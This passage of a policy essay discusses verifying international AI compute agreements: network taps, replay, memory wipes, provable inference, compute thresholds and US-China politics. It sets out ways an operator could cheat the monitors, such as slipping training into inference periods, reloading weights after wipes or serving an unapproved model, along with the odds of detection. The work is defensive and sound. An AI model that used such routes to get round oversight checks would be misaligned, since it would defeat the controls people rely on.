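These forecasts are compatible because the Oxford report's is for a harder task under worse conditions. But the difference matters for Plan A's dates. If serious work began in early 2027 and took one to two years, the equipment would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029, just in time for the scenario's deal. If it took three years, the equipment would be ready in early 2030, so a pause that began in 2029 would have to go without it for some time.

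It is also unclear how much time either forecast allows for installation. If an average rack held 1,000 of the scenario's roughly 280 million H100-equivalents, engineers would have to fit taps to 280,000 racks, or about 770 a day to finish within a year. Putting taps around groups of racks would reduce the number needed, but a working prototype in 2028 would still leave very little time to manufacture them.

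When the technology is ready could depend even more on the required rigor than on funding. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's traffic monitor is quick to set up but relies on the prover's honesty. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposed three much stricter standards, such as accounting for more than 95 percent of a data center's computation, but reported no known prototype that met any of them. A deal between friendly companies could perhaps start with something like the traffic monitor, while a deal between the United States and China would need something much closer to those standards.

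### Amodo Design's status review

Amodo Design has graded the 17 engineering tasks behind Plan A's system of taps and replay. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project based on the same plan, Amodo rated four tasks as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one, memory wipes, as uncertain. Those numbers add up to 18, perhaps because memory wipes also appear under another grade. Either way, roughly three-quarters of the tasks have not started or are not on track.

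*Fides* gives the status of nine tasks individually:

| Status | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Active | Replay algorithms; ways to work around differences between inference results |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; inference software with reproducible results; reproducible network traffic |
| Not on track | Security of the replay server; reporting of results; "wardens" that block hidden signals |
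| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

Six of the other eight are physical jobs, such as installing taps, shielding the equipment and inspecting the site. The remaining two are replay algorithms for frontier models and attempts to defeat replay.

The "not started" grade for taps and bandwidth limits probably refers to versions for a full-scale data center, since Amodo Design lists tap design among its current projects and has built a prototype bandwidth cap for a single tray.

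Some of these tasks are likely to hold up others. Taps come first, because replay has nothing to check until a tap has recorded it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes several unsolved problems with them. An optical splitter that sends half the light to the verifier weakens the original signal by

$$10 \log_{10} 2 \approx 3 \text{ decibels.}$$

If the cable can't spare the light that the tap diverts, the receiving chip will make errors. An amplifier would fix this, but it would put a powered device where the design had only glass, and both sides would have to inspect it. Fast links also spread their data over several parallel lanes, so a tap has to capture every lane and put the data back together. Cankaya adds that somebody needs to check whether factories could make enough taps and optical switches in time.

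The security of the replay server is less urgent for research, since engineers can test replay on public models with invented prompts. But a real agreement would have to wait for a secure server, because no company or army would send its secrets to one that might leak them. Reproducible inference software seems less of an obstacle, since DiFR can work without it.

Cankaya wants experts to attack the design on paper before anyone builds it in a laboratory. Testers normally have to wait for a working system, and a serious flaw found then could force the designers to start over. Attacking the design first would reveal at least some of the flaws early and at little expense.

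A long list of tasks is also risky in itself. If each of the 17 had a 95 percent chance of being finished on time, and the chances were independent, the probability that all of them were would be

$$0.95^{17} \approx 42\%.$$

If each task had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed would be 17 percent. This estimate is too low if some tasks turn out to be optional, and too high if one shortage, such as a lack of hardware engineers, delays many tasks at once.

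Software can progress much faster than hardware. *Fides* includes a signed log that exposes later changes, a simple memory wipe and a hashing scheme, and its code passes 108 automated tests. In one demonstration, a simulated device slips a training step into each period of inference. The checks have about a 46 percent chance of catching it in each period, so after ten periods the chance is

$$1 - 0.54^{10} \approx 99.8\%.$$

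*Fides* generates its own artificial records of chip activity. According to its documentation, nobody has started the engineering work needed to connect the software to real chips. The project also includes a cryptographic check that catches a forbidden operation with certainty, but only if the operation appears in the device's record, and a cheater would try to keep it out. For now, *Fides* mostly shows that bookkeeping is a small part of the problem.

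### Who would build it, and with what money?

Demand for the technology grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress responded in August with recommendations that include a program to speed up verification.

Its main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, which industry would lead together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's center for evaluating AI. The consortium would:

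- build and deploy prototypes
- provide shared hardware on which companies, government and nonprofits can test them
- run prize competitions with philanthropic money
- coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center

Separately, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund verification research.

The verifiable data center would probably do the most to get the checks used outside the laboratory. A company with paying customers has little reason to let engineers cut its cables and erase its memory, but a site designed for verification could have taps and shielding from the start. Such a site would be less useful for learning how to refit existing data centers, which Plan A also requires. Prizes seem best suited to finding flaws, since outsiders can attack a prototype without building one.

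The Institute for Progress also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and has previously recommended a staff of 184. The money would have to cover all of CAISI's work on AI, including evaluations and advice to the rest of government.

Deployment would cost far more. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware at "single-digit billions". Even $1 billion would cover the proposed CAISI budget for about 12 years. Spread over 280,000 racks, $5 billion would come to about $18,000 per rack. MIRI's estimate for shielding parts alone works out to roughly $4,000 to $19,000 per rack, so shielding every rack might use up most or all of the money. An early, cruder system could omit some of the shielding.

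The shortage of people may be harder to fix than the shortage of money. Cankaya says the field urgently needs people with experience in networking, hardware, security or starting companies. Just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May 2026 workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, and the workshop's program covered much more than checks on training. Kokotajlo wants technology companies to set up divisions to build kits for converting existing data centers to inference only.

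Engineers also lack a customer who can tell them what to build. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* attributes slow progress partly to the absence of a shared vision, and Amodo Design asks companies and governments which claims they most want to verify. A government could answer this now at almost no cost. If it cared only about large training runs, for example, engineers could focus on data-transfer limits and leave the harder work on replay for later.

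### What if a deal came before the tools were ready?

The Institute for Progress thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably depend on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. A government might be able to enforce a training ban on its own companies by threatening legal action, without any new technology. But that would not reassure a rival that suspected the government itself of training a model in secret.

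A complete shutdown is the easiest measure to verify. A large AI data center uses so much electricity that inspectors could use ordinary power meters to confirm that it was off. They would also have to count the chips and seal the building to prevent anyone from moving the chips to a secret site. But everyone would lose access to existing models, perhaps for a year or more while engineers finished the equipment. The Institute for Progress warns that without preparation, public pressure could push politicians into badly designed measures of this kind.

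Inspections would let some data centers keep running but would need a lot of people. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes about five employees, so a staff the size of the proposed CAISI could cover fewer than 40 posts even if it did nothing else. Inspectors also can't tell whether a running rack is training by looking at it.

Inspectors would be more useful if they first made training physically harder. They could unplug the back-end network and connect each rack through a slow link supplied by the verifier. Fast Ethernet, a standard from the 1990s, carries at most 12.5 megabytes per second, close to the cap that Plan A's supporters discuss. This would need no new technology, and the inspectors would mainly look for extra cables. By the earlier estimate, though, such a cap might slow a determined cheater only tenfold. That slowdown might be acceptable for a few months, especially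 if the operators also switched off any racks they didn't need.

Plan A accepts something similar. *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan's first deal as a crude stopgap that the parties put together in a rush and later replace with a more mature system. They could close most data centers at first and reopen them one at a time as engineers install the equipment. Companies would probably choose to reopen their newest sites first, since these do the most computing per inspector.

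The parties could also install taps before the replay servers were ready. Cankaya's design separates recording the evidence from evaluating it, so a tap could store hashes from the first day and the verifier could check them a year later, provided the operator had kept its records. A late check can't undo a training run, but a government tempted to cheat would know that the evidence already existed and that its rival could eventually examine it.

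## What kinds of agreement could it support?

Inference-only verification works best for a complete pause on training, because during a pause any training on a monitored chip breaks the rules. An agreement that allows some training could use the same checks on chips that serve customers, but would need other evidence about the chips that train models.

### A full pause on training

If the checks worked, they would show that the monitored chips had done no large-scale training and had run only models on the agreed list. The parties would also need a count of the world's chips and a cut-off date for the list, so that a company couldn't train a new model in secret and claim it was an old one. The checks would reveal little about research, small adjustments to models or the purpose of each request.

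A pause could also rely on different chips. Berkeley professors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain this idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They belong to a group of more than two dozen researchers who proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also set up the chips to run only approved models.

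This would move much of the inspection to a few chip designers and factories, which seems easier than monitoring thousands of racks. But the chips already in data centers could still train models, including those in the Texas facility where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. Those data centers would need data-transfer limits and the other checks until the chips wore out.

Plan S, the stricter alternative to Plan A, would keep training stopped for about a decade and also ban research into better algorithms. The AI Futures Project expects Plan S to slow AI progress at least tenfold. It considers the plan simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong, but suspects that the parties would need something like Plan A afterward. The technical checks would serve the same purpose as in the first year of Plan A, but would have to keep working for much longer.

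A research ban would make it harder for a small hidden project to catch up, since it would need better algorithms to do so. But a device on a cable can't detect research. MIRI lists more than 20 ways to verify limits on research, such as international search warrants and reviews of AI training code. Software could do the first review and alert a person only if something looked suspicious, which would protect most of a company's secrets. MIRI considers whistleblower protections the easiest measure because they need no new technology.

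### A ban above a compute threshold

Instead of banning all training, governments could ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation. A common rule of thumb for the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times T,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses per token and $T$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights reaches $10^{24}$ operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

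MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are low, since DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires, and the parties could change the numbers later.

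Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", a structured argument that a particular system is safe. AI safety is still too poorly understood for that, so they use thresholds on computation, which is only a proxy for danger.

Inference-only verification would show that chips declared for inference had not contributed to a forbidden training run. How strict the verification must be depends on the compute threshold. Suppose a cheater has 100,000 chips that each do $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, roughly what a current high-end chip might manage in practice. The table shows how long the cheater would need to reach two thresholds.

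| Slowdown from the checks | Time to $10^{24}$ operations | Time to $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10 times | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100 times | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 times | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 times | 3 years | 320 years |

A hundredfold slowdown might be enough to enforce a limit of $10^{26}$ operations, but it would be nearly useless for MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$. Slow networking would not be much of an obstacle at that lower limit either, because a single rack of 72 such chips could reach it in just over five months without exchanging data with other racks.

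Memory wipes would help here, because the rack could do only about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations in the 12 hours between wipes, which is below even the threshold for monitoring. However, a 70-billion-weight model is only about 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a cheater could reload it after each wipe in two hours through a cap of 10 MB/s and continue. The verifier would need taps and replay to notice that the 70 gigabytes weren't prompts.

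For legal training, someone has to count the operations, and it is hard to settle what the count should include. A developer could train a model with $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, then start a "new" run of the same size from the result. Each run would be legal, but training the finished model would have taken $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The parties would therefore have to trace the earlier models each model was built from and add up all the computation used to train them.

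Reinforcement learning creates another loophole. Generating a token takes about $2N$ operations, compared with $6N$ for training on it. If a developer generates ten rollouts for each one it trains on, about 77 percent of the computation is inference, which a rule that counted only the training steps would miss. Cankaya finds that such totals are as inadequate as figures for the split between training and inference.

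Better algorithms would also weaken the threshold. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a legal training run of $10^{24}$ operations could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. This helps explain why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training.

### A duty to declare large training runs

A weaker agreement would allow large training runs as long as developers declared them. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report runs above $10^{26}$ operations, until President Trump rescinded it in 2025. California has since passed a law with the same threshold. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains why such thresholds are becoming less useful. Developers increasingly improve results by using more computation to run a model, so the amount used in pretraining reveals less about what the model can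 do.

Inference-only verification would make it harder to leave a training run undeclared. If a company said that half its chips served customers, the checks could confirm that those chips weren't helping with a secret run. They would not show whether a declaration about the other half was accurate. The agreement would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and its main benefit would be to give other governments a warning.

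Several members of the AI Futures Project now favor a broader kind of declaration as a first step. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly any limit short of switching off the chips requires audited reporting, since a cheater could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching.

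A chip reported as "serving customers" also has to be working for outside customers rather than for the company itself. Lifland points out that a company could ask its own public model to do AI research and then use the results internally.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power, while 51 percent serves customers. Dean and Larsen argue that simple record-keeping would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, the true research share could be as high as 26 percent, still far below 66. The same error would be far more serious under a full pause, because it would exceed the roughly 1 percent of computing power expected to stay hidden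 under Plan A.

### A pause followed by verified training

A staged deal uses inference-only verification for its first stage and keeps it afterward at sites that serve customers. When training resumes, inspectors would have to supervise as some sites are converted back to training. A converted data center regains its back-end network and stops wiping its memory every few hours, so it loses the physical barriers that slowed cheating. The parties would probably want these sites to be few and well separated from the rest.

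The end of the pause could also be abrupt if researchers had built up a stock of unused algorithms, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Inference-only verification would give no warning of this. The parties could reduce the danger by also limiting the computing power used for research, or by gradually raising the ceiling on permitted models.

### How the published designs compare

MIRI's draft is also staged, but it starts with weaker measures and builds up to the full ban, whereas Plan A starts with a strict pause and loosens it. MIRI's order would let governments gain experience before they gave up much, but training would continue in the meantime.

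The draft also makes inference-only verification part of a wider system. Monitors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. If they are training, monitors then establish how large the run is. Clusters below 16 H100-equivalents would stay outside the system. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the ban's threshold of $10^{24}$ operations, but under three weeks to reach the approval threshold of $10^{22}$, so exempt clusters could evade the approval requirement much more easily than the ban.

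*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers a different rule, under which developers may widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security. Verifying this rule requires identifying the model more than ruling out training, because a data center could train models without breaking the rule as long as it served only evaluated models to customers.

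Their scheme has six layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. A cheater has to defeat all six to avoid detection. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be $1 - 0.5^6$, or about 98 percent. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a state that can tamper with devices may also be able to intimidate employees.

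*Verification for International AI Governance* examines several possible agreements and doesn't argue for a particular one.

| Design | Limits and exemptions | Role of inference-only verification |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | No new training at first, then training up to an agreed level of capability; small chip owners need not declare | Enforces the pause, then covers private sites |
| Plan S | No training for about a decade and no research into better algorithms | Enforces the pause throughout |
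| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No runs above $10^{24}$ operations; approval from $10^{22}$; clusters under 16 H100-equivalents exempt | Separates inference from training before monitors examine the run |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules for work on thousands of chips; smaller uses exempt | Confirms that only evaluated models serve customers |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Depends on the agreement | Covers the inference part of wider rules |

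### What would training verification require?

Suppose an agreement permits a training run of at most $10^{25}$ operations, with a published method and no forbidden data. The developer would keep a record of its data and of saved versions of the weights, and the verifier would replay a random stretch of training between two saved versions, much as in Shavit's scheme. The last version would have to match the file the developer deployed.

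Replay is the part that takes the most computing. If 100,000 chips take ten seconds for each training step, a replay server with 100 chips of the same kind would need almost three hours to repeat one step, even if the model and its working data fit into the server's memory. If the developer saved the weights only once every 100 steps, the server would need more than 11 days to replay the training between one saved version and the next. By contrast, a few chips can replay a chatbot's answer in seconds.

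Saving more often shortens each replay but takes more storage. At 10 terabytes per saved version, a three-month run with one version every 100 steps would produce about 78,000 terabytes. Storing that much would cost under €2 million by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of disk prices, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Saving every step would cost 100 times as much.

Even a perfect replay would show only that the developer followed its declared recipe. The verifier would still have to check that the recipe was complete, for example that the training data didn't contain answers from a forbidden model. It would also need to test what the finished model could do, which computation alone doesn't reveal. The developer would have to expose its training data and methods to the replay server, or rely on cryptographic proofs. The most detailed design for such proofs still has 13 open problems.

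### Which should engineers build first?

In December 2026, Lui cautioned against placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, an approach in which she sees growing interest among verification researchers. She doesn't consider it useless or want work on it to stop, nor does she recommend rushing into training verification. She accepts that training verification is arguably more demanding, but notes that it would allow some training to continue.

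The case for starting with inference is still strong because doing so is easier, lets existing services keep running and leaves training methods alone. David (in Somerville) thinks that tools closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely.

Inference checks are also improving quickly. In November 2026, researchers from Anthropic and several other institutions released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a possible tool for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE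 models* (2026), a proof took about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference.

A factor of 72 is far below the factor of a million from the informal experiment on proofs. The two numbers may not be comparable, because that experiment reproduced a chip's exact rounding on tiny models. At a factor of 72, an operator that used 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs could prove about one token in 72,000, compared with one in a billion at a factor of a million. The prototype still needs outside scrutiny, and its developers don't promise that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

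Plan A's timetable supports Lui's caution. The pause starts in 2029 and research restarts in 2030. A working version of the proof system for training would take about three years to build, by its designers' estimate, so engineers would have to begin by early 2027 to have it ready for the restart. If governments funded only inference checks, they could reach the end of the pause with no reliable way to supervise new training. They would then have to extend the pause, perhaps for years, or let training resume on trust.

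Preparing for only one kind of deal is also risky. Governments might reject a full pause and settle for a threshold or a duty to declare large runs, and inference checks would then cover only some of the chips. Much of the equipment would serve both inference and training verification, since both need an inventory of chips, network taps, shielded replay servers and ways to stop hidden signals. It seems sensible to build these shared parts first and finish the inference checks, while a smaller group works on training verification from the beginning.

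### Example: installing an updated model

Suppose a data center serves a permitted model with a trillion weights, and the operator wants to replace it with an improved version.

**Under a pause**, the main question is when the new version was finished. The operator submits the file's hash, and officials look for it in a register of models that companies deposited before the cut-off date. A match shows that the file existed before that date. The parties might still reject a model capable enough to speed up AI research.

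If the hash isn't in the register, the officials should normally refuse. They could make an exception for a compressed copy of the permitted model, because compression can change every number in the file without any training. The officials could confirm that the file is such a copy by compressing the listed weights themselves and comparing hashes.

Repairs are harder to judge. If users discover that the permitted model will explain how to attack a hospital's computers, the best remedy might be a little more training, which a strict pause forbids. The operator could instead add a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or take the model offline. The parties could also allow small repairs at a supervised site, but they would then need some way to verify training during the pause.

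After approval, the parties add the hash to the whitelist and installation can begin. The operator wipes the racks and loads the weights from a server that the verifier trusts. Taps and replay then confirm that this model is producing the answers.

**Under a staged deal** that has reached verified training, the work starts before the new version exists. The developer registers the planned run and says how much computation it will use. Suppose the model uses 50 billion weights per token and the update requires 100 billion tokens. The run then takes

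$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (10^{11}) = 3 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. Under MIRI's thresholds, a run of this size would need approval and monitoring. Under Plan A, the developer would also publish its method, and the parties would ask whether the result was likely to exceed the current ceiling on capability.

Training takes place at a separate, monitored site. Inspectors check samples of the run, count the total computation and confirm that the final weights came from the declared process. Evaluators then test the model. If it stays below the ceiling, its hash goes on the whitelist, and the data center installs it as it would under a pause.

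The operator could also use proofs instead of replay. FlashProve needed about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of its 400-billion-weight model, a step it must repeat for each new model. If the time grows in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would take a little over an hour and a half. If the operator then secretly used an unapproved model for 1 percent of requests, proofs for 300 randomly chosen requests would give the verifier a 95 percent chance of detecting the substitution. At the speed FlashProve reached on one H100, proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes, though a larger model would take longer.

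## Would governments accept such an agreement and keep to it?

No government has accepted inference-only verification or anything like it. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and warn each other about serious incidents, but had not agreed to limit training or admit each other's inspectors.

### What the two governments have agreed

The talks date back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first did not. It made its own announcement in September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for incidents.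 The next exchange is due in November. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

The White House did not specify who would run the US-China channel for AI incidents or which incidents would count, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country.

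In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had recommended this kind of exchange in July. But the competition continued, and the US rule of November 16 on foreign data centers made it harder for Chinese companies to rent AI chips abroad.

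A channel for talks requires much less of a government than a limit on training. A government that sends a warning decides what to put in it, and nobody enters its data centers. To accept a limit, it has to give up something it wants, and it needs to know that its rival has done the same. The United States and China have made at least one promise about AI, a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats as a basis for further talks. But that promise probably didn't require either side to give up much, and it would be very hard to check whether they were keeping it.

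Talks could still help prepare for an agreement. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, describes a coordinating group with technical subgroups, partly modeled on existing military channels, and a procedure for reviewing incidents afterward. Officials who had worked through a few incidents together would be better prepared to discuss an unexplained alarm from a data center. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, is less hopeful. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

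### What they say about limits and inspection

Before the summit, Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI development but insisted that the authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48. Afterward he invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to dinner. Amodei had called for a slower pace. According to thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, Trump said he would make the case for "let's win". AI companies then signed an accord at the White House that includes internal controls and outside review, but it is voluntary.

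China's government emphasizes human control of AI and has not taken a clear position on a slowdown. When Reuters asked on September 14 about the American calls for one, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads this as a response to how Americans had framed the issue rather than a judgment on any particular mechanism. Amodei had combined his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing had good reason to ask whether the slowdown was meant to improve safety or to keep China behind.

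Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators a continuing role inside American AI labs, but Chinese regulators do not give evaluators such a role in China. Inference-only verification would go much further than either arrangement, because it would bring a rival state's engineers into commercial and perhaps military data centers. Beijing might also prefer a larger forum. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, China's top diplomat said his government was speeding up plans for a global AI cooperation organization.

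Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum, which organizes international discussions on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on lessons from past cooperation and consider how to turn broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Inference-only verification would probably need all three, since it would use inspectors for oversight, cryptography for proofs, and network taps as part of the data center's infrastructure.

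Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. They caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. The paper is good evidence that experts on both sides can discuss the subject in the same terms, but much weaker evidence that either government would open a data center to inspection.

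### Would both sides want a deal at the same time?

Plan A expects China to accept limits because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions that expectation. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A rising and confident country might not think it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history.

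One of Plan A's authors replied that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want one. This is a fair answer, but it also shows why an agreement is difficult, since both sides must sign and the side that is ahead has less reason to.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense and foreign policy, considers an agreement that requires only advance notice of large training runs. It suggests that such an agreement is most plausible when neither country can be sure that a temporary lead would last. Both might then value a warning more than the chance to surprise the other. If a large enough lead brought permanent dominance, the leader would have no reason to take part.

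Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects more broadly that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. This seems right about the president's offer in 2029, which happens because the writers think it should. Better verification would make such an offer less risky for a president who already wanted to make it, but it probably wouldn't create that desire.

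### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to the same article, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying the visits would allow. Neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

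A simple calculation shows why engineers can't settle such a number. Suppose a state would gain $G$ from successful cheating and lose $L$ if its rival found out, and that the chance of detection is $P$. On average, cheating does not pay if

$$P > \frac{G}{G + L}.$$

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose by being caught, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the verifier needs a 90 percent chance. Replaying one record in 1,000 gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 false records, which would deter a state only if it valued the gain at less than about 1.7 times the loss. Engineers can estimate the chance of detection, but the gain depends on what a leader thinks a secretly trained model would be worth, and the loss depends on how the rival would respond. A leader who expects the model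 to bring lasting dominance may think almost any risk of detection is worth taking.

An AI agreement might also lead to the same dispute as in 1963. A warehouse with an unusually large power supply could be a hidden data center or an ordinary factory, just as a tremor could be a nuclear test or an earthquake. The parties would have to agree on how many suspicious buildings inspectors could enter each year, and with how much notice. They could again avoid the argument by exempting whatever is hardest to inspect, such as military sites. That would make a deal easier to sign, but a party that wanted to cheat could then put its chips in the exempt sites.

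### Does better checking expose more secrets?

The War on the Rocks article mainly argues that improvements in AI verification can work against each other. More assurance usually requires more access, which may expose valuable secrets. Protecting those secrets leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more access. Better AI makes both sides of the problem worse, because software that finds cheating in the records can also find things the inspected state never meant to reveal.

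The argument builds on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe compare missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, stay where they are and have no civilian use, so another state can count them from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector may also see a company's commercial secrets. An AI data center has some features of each. It is a big building that uses a lot of power, but its chips may serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day.

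Among inference-only checks, this applies most directly to replay. Raising the sampling rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent would make cheating much easier to catch, but at OpenRouter's volume it would also send about 330,000 private exchanges a day through the replay server instead of 33,000. If that server leaked, the higher sampling rate would expose more secrets.

The conflict between assurance and secrecy is a serious design problem, but some improvements to verification avoid it. Exact replay detects smaller changes than replay with a tolerance, without examining more records. Cutting the back-end network provides evidence against training without anyone reading a prompt.

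Inference-only checks also avoid some of the leaks in the article's example, in which a series of reports on declared training runs could reveal how often a lab runs experiments. During a full pause, the monitored chips would run no such experiments. But network taps would still reveal when the chips were busy, because the taps produce more hashes when there is more traffic. If an army's data center suddenly handled three times its usual load, a rival might guess that an operation was about to start. Making each hash cover a fixed period instead of a fixed amount of data could hide these changes, though some periods would then take much more work to replay.

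The article proposes a standard for all such equipment, "filterability", under which the inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's tap gives both sides a copy of the same light signal, which is meant to meet the standard for what leaves the tap. Stored data is harder to judge, because a state has to consider what a rival's future AI might infer from records that seem harmless now. The article acknowledges that it is still a conjecture whether any system can meet the standard against a determined state.

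### Who would decide that somebody had cheated?

The agreement in the War on the Rocks article would set up a technical office that both countries govern. The office would compare the records with the chip count and could request access to a site if the two didn't match. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is much less specific. Its scenario includes a dispute in 2031, after a Chinese company makes progress toward AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because such a model could learn dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. The president calls Xi, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and each country's regulators work out the details.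 In general, a training practice becomes illegal when most nations consider it unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. Countries sign agreements partly to avoid fighting out each disagreement from the beginning, as with the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. The critic suspects that the procedure is missing because a rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. With only two members, nobody can break a tie, and neither country would want to give a third the deciding vote.

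A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and he invited better proposals. He argued that public research plus a strong deterrent would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. The critic responded that the lack of rules would itself keep governments from joining. In the critic's view, officials in Beijing or Washington would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could cripple their country's economy.

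The critic's objection is weaker for the pause than for what comes afterward. Whether particular chips trained a model is a factual question, and engineers can often get closer to the answer by repeating a test or opening a machine. But honest experts may disagree about whether a new kind of training is too dangerous, because that is a matter of judgment. A pause could therefore begin with fairly simple rules. For example, a rack that failed a replay could stay off until both sides had examined it, and only an unexplained pattern of failures would go to political leaders. Some such filter is essential, since even an honest data center could set off dozens of false alarms, too many for a president to raise each one with Xi.

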